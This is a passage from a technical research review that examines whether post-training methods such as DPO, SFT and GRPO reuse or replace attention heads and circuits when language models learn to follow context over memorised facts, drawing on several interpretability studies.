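Each circuit covers around half of the model's heads, so these figures should be compared with chance. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. SFT retained only 6 percentage points more than chance, and reinforcement learning retained 17 more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete retention, SFT scores .11 and reinforcement learning scores .34.

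Both kinds of training may have replaced much of the circuit, but the retention figures would also be low if the search returned a somewhat different half of the heads each time. This is plausible given how much other search methods vary. Running the search again on the unchanged checkpoint would show how much of the turnover is due to training.

Another reason for caution is that reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, yet the final model's circuit had more of the original heads than the SFT model's did. Reinforcement learning may have restored heads that SFT had displaced, as the study suggests, or many heads may be borderline members of the circuit that small changes move in or out. The final model had both kinds of training, so the comparison also can't show what reinforcement learning alone would have preserved.

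Gupta and Gupta found all eight top conflict heads unchanged after SFT on the same 3B checkpoint. Both results can be true, because the tasks differed and the few most important heads can stay in place while many of the heads in a list of nearly 300 change. In the science study, SFT and reinforcement learning preserved the circuit about equally well when the model had learned little of the new task, and SFT preserved less of it than reinforcement learning only as accuracy rose. Conflict SFT may not have reached that point, since its training was short and its gain moderate.

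### Do connections change more than components?

Fine-tuning could also change how heads interact without changing which heads are involved. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by fine-tuning Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem, including addition and subtraction, number sequences and least common multiples. They argue that fine-tuning mostly strengthened what was already there in earlier studies, including that of Prakash and colleagues, because those studies used general training data or tasks the pretrained model could already do. They therefore chose problems on which the model started with low accuracy.

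Wang and colleagues kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores at the start of fine-tuning and at ten later checkpoints. To calculate a rate of change for nodes, they took the average number that entered or left the circuit from each checkpoint to the next and divided it by the number of nodes in the first circuit. They calculated a rate for edges in the same way. In the three tasks shown, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly reorganises the connections into a new circuit.

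The comparison is biased towards that conclusion, though, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. Suppose a head has ten edges in the circuit, and each has an independent 30% chance of dropping out before the next checkpoint. On average the head loses three edges, but it leaves the circuit only if all ten drop out, a probability of about 6 in a million. Edges would therefore change more than nodes even if the changes were entirely random.

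There is some evidence that the edge changes aren't pure noise. Wang and colleagues used them to decide which layers should get more trainable parameters in LoRA, the training method behind Goat. Accuracy was 2.46% higher on average than with ordinary LoRA of a similar size. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that layers with many edge changes matter for learning the task.

An edge changes when its score crosses the cut-off, because the first component now writes something different or because the output is now more sensitive to what the second component receives. This doesn't mean that training created a new link, since every head can already read whatever earlier components add to the residual stream.

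Wang and colleagues' argument implies that context faithfulness should be a favourable case for reuse. The 1.5B starting checkpoint already followed the context on more than half of its decided CounterFact answers, so DPO was strengthening an existing behaviour. But their findings also point to a gap in the evidence, because Gupta and Gupta remove whole heads, which can't show whether L8.H3, for example, affects the answer through different later components after DPO. Path patching from L8.H3 to each of those components, before and after DPO, could show that.

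### Turning a left-to-right model into a diffusion model

The most drastic post-training in this literature converts an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model by continuing to train it. An autoregressive model generates text from left to right, and its heads attend only to the current token and earlier ones. A masked diffusion model fills in blanks over several steps, in any order, and its heads can attend to text on both sides of a blank.

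In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two such pairs: Qwen2.5-7B and its descendant Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B and its descendant DiffuLLaMA. For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 highest-scoring edges. They also calculated the circuit's average layer, giving more weight to layers with higher scores.

| Task | Edge overlap, Qwen and Dream | Edge overlap, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, Qwen to Dream | Average layer, LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA |
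|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming who receives an object | .193 | .088 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Giving a year later than another | .290 | .054 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target | .008 | .032 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | .225 | .018 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

The overlap is a Jaccard index, so .008 means the two circuits shared only about 16 of the 1,000 edges in each. In the first two tasks, the text before the answer determines it. In the other two, the model has to satisfy a constraint on the whole expression or fit a phrase to the text on both sides. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves old computation where it still suits the task and reorganises it where the task needs wider coordination.

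The depth figures support this conclusion better than the edge overlaps do. The circuits for number puzzles and missing phrases moved to much earlier layers in both model pairs. But Qwen and Dream shared more edges for missing phrases than for naming the recipient, the opposite of the predicted order.

Shared edges can also matter a lot even when overlap is low. For naming the recipient, an overlap of .193 means about 324 shared edges out of 1,000. Removing them reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing an equal number of random edges that the models didn't share left it at 92.4%, so the edges that survived conversion were evidently among the most important. For the number puzzles, removing the early-layer structures in the converted models hurt performance much more than removing random or late ones, so the shift to early layers seems to matter for the task too.

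All these comparisons use only problems that both models in a pair solved. This ensures that each circuit comes from a successful computation, but it excludes the problems that only the post-trained model solved. Dream solved 47.7% of the number puzzles and Qwen 23.6%, but both solved only 20.3%, so the analysis left out more than half of Dream's successes. A study of context faithfulness that kept only prompts on which both models followed the context would likewise leave out every prompt on which DPO had switched the model to following it.

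Conversion to diffusion simultaneously changes the objective, the training data and which tokens each head can attend to, so its effects are weak evidence of what a short run of DPO would do. They do show that a descendant model doesn't always keep its parent's connections.

### The same head with a different job

Post-training can also keep every head and change what one of them does. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, studied this in small models trained from scratch on artificial data. The models had to infer from examples which kind of fact to recall. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," a model should answer "Greece" rather than, say, the date of the building. Context and memory work together in this task, so there is no knowledge conflict.

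After pretraining, the models could recall facts when the text indicated which kind of fact was needed, but scored close to zero when they had to infer the kind from bare pairs. Fine-tuning on pairs for half the subjects taught them to make this inference for the other half too. The models had already learned the facts about those other subjects in pretraining, and fine-tuning gave them a new way to access those facts.

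To see how, Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer model with three attention heads and no MLP blocks. Its pretraining text contained an explicit token for the kind of fact, such as "country". One head, the relation head, attended to that token and promoted every country. Another, the subject head, attended to the subject and suppressed every fact that didn't belong to it. Their theoretical account of the two heads gives these scores for the Parthenon:

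| Possible answer | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Italy | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Date of the Parthenon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Date of the Colosseum | 0 | −1 | −1 |

During fine-tuning, the prompts no longer contained the token "country". The subject head kept the same function, but the relation head now attended to "Canada" and "Italy" and promoted every country. Both the reading and writing weights of the relation head had to change. In the theoretical analysis, the writing weights change first and learn to map any country to all countries. Attending to the example countries helps the answer only after that change, so the reading weights change in the next step.

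This would be perfect reuse if measured by head overlap, although one head had acquired a new trigger for its old output. The model had only three heads, so it had little opportunity to recruit others, and the result doesn't show that larger models would also repurpose heads instead of adding them. Vasudeva and colleagues also note that the model can learn a different mechanism with another random seed.

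The same thing could happen in a knowledge conflict. DPO might leave L8.H3 at the top of the list while making it attend to different words in the prompt. An easy first check would be to compare its attention on the same prompts before and after training.

### Signs of added heads in a faithfulness-trained model

If training for context faithfulness added important heads, several of the tests described so far should give different results than if it reused existing ones.

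| Test | Expected result if training had added important heads | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the head search after training | New heads near the top whose removal hardly mattered before | Gupta and Gupta found at most one newcomer in the top eight; weaker newcomers remain possible |
| Run the old circuit alone in the trained model | It reproduces little of the gain | This needs a full circuit, and Gupta and Gupta claim only a causal head set |
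| Subtract the old direction from the trained model | Little effect on the gain | Subtraction strongly reduces context following, but how much of the effect falls on the gain is unclear |

The direction test is the least useful for telling new heads from old ones, because either kind of head could write along the old direction or a new one.

The head that entered the top eight after DPO may have little to do with conflicts, since SFT without conflicts also brought a new head into the top eight. The drop in the logit difference for the DPO head before training would show whether it was new or had already ranked just below the cut-off.

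To find new heads with weaker effects, a researcher could start with the heads whose drops grew during DPO and discard those whose drops grew as much in the GRPO models. Removing the remaining heads as a group from both the checkpoint and the DPO model would then show whether training had made the group important. The test needs fresh prompts, including some on which the model switched from answering from memory to answering from context.

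Suppose DPO raised the logit difference on those prompts by 2.0. If removing the group lowers the logit difference by 1.5 in the DPO model and by 0.1 in the checkpoint, the gain shrinks to 0.6, which would be strong evidence that the group became important through training. If removal lowers it by 1.5 in both models, the gain stays at 2.0 and the checkpoint was already using those heads. Park and colleagues' baseline apparently also used the heads that later "emerged" during SFT.

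## What shared heads imply about where the gain comes from

Gupta and Gupta conclude that the gains from DPO and conflict SFT largely depend on machinery the starting checkpoint already had. Part of their evidence is that almost the same attention heads matter before and after training. Getting from shared heads to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. The starting checkpoint needs a small set of heads to follow the context in a conflict.
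2. After training, almost the same heads matter most.
3. The trained model follows the context more often because those heads now push harder towards the context answer.
4. They push harder because training amplified something the checkpoint already did.

The head searches support premises 1 and 2. Overlap alone doesn't establish premise 3, because a head can stay essential while the gain comes from somewhere else. Suppose removing L8.H3 lowers the logit difference by 3 both before and after DPO, and DPO trained a late-layer MLP block to add 2 in favor of the context answer. L8.H3 would rank first both times but contribute nothing to the gain. The search would also miss the MLP block, because the search removes only heads.

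Premise 4 can be false even if premise 3 is true. For example, DPO might have built a new computation in an early layer that marks the context answer, which makes the old heads attend more to that answer. Something similar may have happened in the cue-following experiments of Gupta and colleagues, where much of the change in Tulu-3-8B came through layers below the reader heads.

On HotpotQA, where the passages don't contradict the model's memory, the 1.5B model scored .442 before DPO and .444 after it, so DPO didn't make it better at extracting answers from passages. Its gain when passages do contradict its memory more likely comes from how it chooses between two answers it could already produce. GRPO with the answer reward improved the HotpotQA score but not the choice of source, and the top eight heads stayed the same. A model can therefore get much better at a related skill without any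 change in which heads are in the top eight.

### The same locations with new content

Du and colleagues found a case in which post-training kept the locations where a model stores facts but changed part of their contents. To find these locations, they ran the model on a true statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" and a false one such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the residual stream at one layer and one token from the true run into the false run, and measured how far this shifted the model's answer from "false" to "true". They repeated this for every layer and token to map the locations that mattered.

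For Llama-3.1-8B and two post-trained versions of it, the maps correlated at about .98 or higher on all seven datasets. (Du and colleagues had set the weaker half of each map's range to zero, which hides changes at less important locations.)

Du and colleagues then patched vectors between models. Vectors from the pretrained model almost always worked in the post-trained ones, but vectors from the post-trained models often failed in the pretrained one. They conclude that post-training kept the old representations of facts usable and also developed new ones, which the maps alone would not have shown.

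These patches replaced the whole residual stream, and the prompts involved no conflict between context and memory. Still, a single head could change in the same way, and L8.H3 might write something after DPO that the checkpoint's later layers can't use. Patches from the fine-tuned model into the original did work in the entity-tracking experiments by Prakash and colleagues, so compatibility probably varies with the behaviour and the training.

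### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Post-training can also change a model's behaviour a lot while barely changing its internal mechanisms. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to train the pretrained model GPT-2 medium to prefer ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences over toxic ones. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from .453 to .208.

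Lee and colleagues looked for the source of the toxic text in the MLP blocks, each of which writes a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The block compares the residual stream $x$ with each key $k_i$, and the function $\phi$ turns the match into a weight on the vector $v_i$. Some of these vectors are toxic, meaning that they raise the logits of insults and swear words. DPO barely changed any of the model's parameters, including the toxic vectors and their keys. But tiny changes to many earlier MLP vectors added up to move $x$ away from the toxic keys, so the toxic vectors got less weight.

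Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic vectors by ten to confirm that the model could still produce toxic text. The toxicity score rose to .458, about its level before DPO. They describe DPO as bypassing the ability rather than removing it.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later disputed how much of the reduction this explains. Patching the toxic vectors' post-DPO activations into the pretrained models reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction, depending on the model. The tenfold amplification had shown that the toxic vectors could produce toxic text, but not that weakening them caused most of the drop.

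The same gap exists for the conflict heads. Gupta and Gupta have shown that the DPO model still relies on them, but without a patching test we can't tell whether they account for 2.5% of the gain or nearly all of it. The toxicity figures aren't a good guide because DPO can suppress toxic text in many ways, whereas following the context requires some component to promote the context answer. The conflict heads may well account for a larger share of the gain as a result.

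### Why GRPO made so little use of the heads

None of the five GRPO arms gained much, although we might expect any reasonable training method to use heads for following the context if the checkpoint already had them. The final reinforcement learning stage in Tulu and OLMo did strengthen the effect of cues, so this isn't a general weakness of reinforcement learning.

One reason is that four of the five arms never rewarded the model for choosing context over memory. They trained on HotpotQA, where an answer from memory earns the same reward as one from the passage if the two agree.

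The other possible reason is that GRPO learns only from differences in reward between the answers in a group. Each answer gets an advantage, calculated from its reward $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers to the France prompt are London and six are Paris, and London earns 1 and Paris 0. The mean reward is .25 and the standard deviation is .433, so each London answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each Paris answer gets −0.58. If all eight answers are the same, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0 (implementations typically add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). GRPO therefore provides no training signal about the answer on a prompt where the model always fails or always succeeds.

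Gupta and Gupta found no variation in reward between sampled answers on 61.3% of the training items, so GRPO had no reward differences to learn from on those items. The figure was only 6.0% on the evaluation items, and at least one of the eight answers came from the context on 97.8% of the evaluation items. The model could therefore already give the context answer on nearly all of them.

One test of this explanation used a warm start, a short round of SFT on 200 examples before GRPO. The warm start raised the hit rate, the share of training items with at least one context answer among the eight, from .380 to .453. It also raised the update rate by .023 (p = .012). Running the same GRPO recipe afterwards added only .001 to the update rate (p = .91).

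This doesn't refute the explanation, because the share of items whose eight answers all earned the same reward stayed at about 62%. After the warm start, the model gave no context answer in eight attempts on 54.7% of items. If both figures cover the same items, on at least 7% of them the model gave the context answer at least once and still earned eight equal rewards, most likely because all eight answers were right. The warm start may have moved some items from constant failure to constant success, which is no more useful to GRPO. Gupta and Gupta say that a stronger intervention might work.

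A better test would train only on items where the rewards vary. Rewards varied on 94% of the evaluation items, which suggests that such items are easy to find. The researchers could use similar items from outside the test set and reward the context answer. Their GRPO arm on conflicts comes closest to this and gained very little, but it had just one run, and they don't report how often its rewards varied.

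### Rewarding the use of evidence

Other researchers have got much larger gains from reinforcement learning by changing the reward or the training data. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, worked on a related skill, finding the evidence for an answer in documents of up to 64,000 tokens. They divide each document into numbered chunks, and the model lists the chunks it needs before it answers. (They call the part of the model's output that selects chunks a "grounding head", but it isn't an attention head.)

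Their analysis explains why a reward for the final answer alone teaches this skill so slowly. Suppose a question requires three chunks, and the model initially selects each one independently with a probability of .1. Selecting one of them improves the answer only if the other two are there as well, which has a probability of .01. The training signal for selecting that chunk is at most

$$p(1-p)\times\delta\times\Pr(\text{others selected}) = .1 \times .9 \times 1 \times .01 = .0009$$

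where $p$ is the probability of selecting it and $\delta$ is the most it can add to the reward, here 1. Paying a reward of 1 for the chunk itself adds a signal of $p(1-p)$, or .09, which is 100 times as large.

Chen and colleagues score the whole selection for accuracy and completeness, and give a tenth of that score as reward even when the answer is wrong. Eight wrong answers can then receive different rewards if they cite different chunks, which gives GRPO a training signal. Small differences are enough, because dividing by the standard deviation scales them up.

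*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained directly on knowledge conflicts. The researchers had GPT-4o write passages and questions based on facts from Wikidata, and built 10,000 examples of four kinds: passages that state the answer plainly, passages that require several steps of reasoning, mixtures of unrelated passages, and passages with a false answer. In their method, CANOE, the model reasons first, then gives a long answer and a short one. It is rewarded for a correct short answer, for the right format, and for a long answer from which it can recover the short answer without seeing the passage.

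| Model and training | What earns a reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO on conflicts (Gupta and Gupta) | The false answer in the context | CounterFact, update rate | .558 | .566 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CANOE (Si and colleagues) | Short answer, long answer and format | ConFiQA, accuracy | 61.0% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M, standard GRPO (Chen and colleagues) | Final answer | RULER-QA, accuracy | 75.2% | 73.2% |
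| Qwen2.5-14B-1M, LongRLVR (Chen and colleagues) | Final answer and right chunks | RULER-QA, accuracy | 75.2% | 88.9% |

RULER-QA tests question answering over long texts that don't conflict with the model's memory, so Chen and colleagues' result doesn't show that their reward would make a model more faithful to its context. It might not, since Gupta and Gupta's citation arm also rewarded citing the right passages and hardly improved in its single run.

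Si and colleagues' result is the better evidence that GRPO can improve context faithfulness. On ConFiQA, their 7B model beat versions trained with Context-DPO (70.6%) and with SFT on the same 10,000 examples (69.8%). On FaithEval, its score rose from 56.1% to 70.5%, while the Context-DPO version's score fell to 45.7%.

Ordinary GRPO on the same data produced most of this improvement without the elaborate rewards. It raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on short-answer tasks from 51.9% to 66.6%, compared with 73.1% for the full method. Accuracy still reached 67.8% with true passages in place of the false ones. These averages include tasks without conflicts, so they may overstate how well the model would follow a false passage if it had never trained on one.

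Several other differences could explain why GRPO worked for Si and colleagues but not for Gupta and Gupta. Si and colleagues used larger models and more varied training questions, and their models reasoned before answering, which may have made the eight answers to each question less alike.

Ordinary GRPO also led the Llama model to copy stretches of the passage when the task called for a full written answer, and its quality score on long answers fell from 64.3 to 23.5. A model can therefore score higher on the usual short-answer measures of faithfulness partly by learning to copy.

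Neither Si and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compares attention heads in their main experiments. Gupta and Gupta also cite *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trains with GRPO and an explicit reward for grounding answers in evidence. Models like these would be the most informative to search next, because the only GRPO models searched so far hardly changed their choice of source. If the heads stayed the same after a large gain from GRPO, reuse would seem less specific to short DPO and SFT runs.

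### Does training elicit abilities or extend them?

The GRPO results bear on a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) question the first view in their title, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Chen and colleagues cite that paper for the view that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mainly sharpens what a model learned in pretraining. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) claim instead, in the subtitle of *ProRL*, that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries".

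Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that reasoning training repurposes representations the base model already had. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) argue in their title that base models know how to reason and that thinking models learn when to do it. As evidence, Gupta and Gupta mention that steering recovered part of the post-training gain in that study, as it did in their own.

All four concern reasoning, where it can be hard to tell whether a model already had an ability. This is easier to tell with knowledge conflicts. The checkpoint gave the context answer at least once in eight attempts on 97.8% of evaluation items, so on nearly all of them training only had to make an existing answer more likely, which is clearly elicitation in terms of output.

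Even if DPO elicits an existing ability to follow context, it may not do so through the original eight heads. Newly recruited heads could raise the probability of an answer that the model already gave one time in eight.

Comparing attention heads at more stages of training would help show where the gain comes from. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) tracks how sensitivity to context changes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Searching for heads at the stages where that sensitivity changes most could show whether the heads change at the same time.

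### What to check before and after training

Some of these measurements are useful before training. The simplest is to sample eight answers to each of a few hundred training prompts, score them with the planned reward, and find the share of prompts whose eight rewards are all equal. A share near 60% is a warning that GRPO will have little to learn from. The prompts have to come from the training set, because the same model had equal rewards on only 6% of the evaluation items.

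A developer can also find the conflict heads and the grounding direction in the starting checkpoint, and test how far a better prompt or steering raises context following. If either produces a large gain, the model can already follow the context much more often and may not need training. But these checks don't predict what a particular recipe will do. The two GRPO arms that Gupta and Gupta searched started from the same heads and direction as DPO.

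The direction is also a weak predictor of which individual answers will change. In Gupta and Gupta's tests, the likelihood margin (the log probability of the context answer minus that of the memorised one) better predicted which items DPO would switch.

The margin probably works better because it measures how close an item already is to switching. If DPO raised every margin by 2, items that started at −0.5 and −1.5 would switch to the context but an item at −4 would not, regardless of their positions along the direction. New heads that raised every margin by 2 would switch the same items, so this result doesn't favour reusing heads over building new ones.

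The size of the weight change is easy to measure after training, but it may not reliably show how much the behaviour changed, because the correlation that Gupta and Gupta found between the two could be chance. A very small update may sometimes indicate that behaviour changed little. The final reinforcement learning stage changed Tulu-3-70B's weights 45 times less than the 8B version's, and Gupta and colleagues found no change in how strongly cues affected the 70B model's answers. But DPO halved GPT-2's toxicity while barely changing any of its parameters, so a small update can still have a large effect.

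Lee and colleagues suggest why the size of the weight change does not track the change in behaviour. Methods such as DPO penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, which favours tiny adjustments spread over many layers, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. That might explain why the weights moved further in Gupta and Gupta's SFT control models than in their DPO models. Testing behaviour directly is more reliable than measuring weight change, and the tests should cover ordinary reading as well as conflicts. After DPO, the HotpotQA score fell from .566 to .536 in Qwen2.5-3B and by .095 in Llama-3.2-3B, a loss that the update rate would not have shown.
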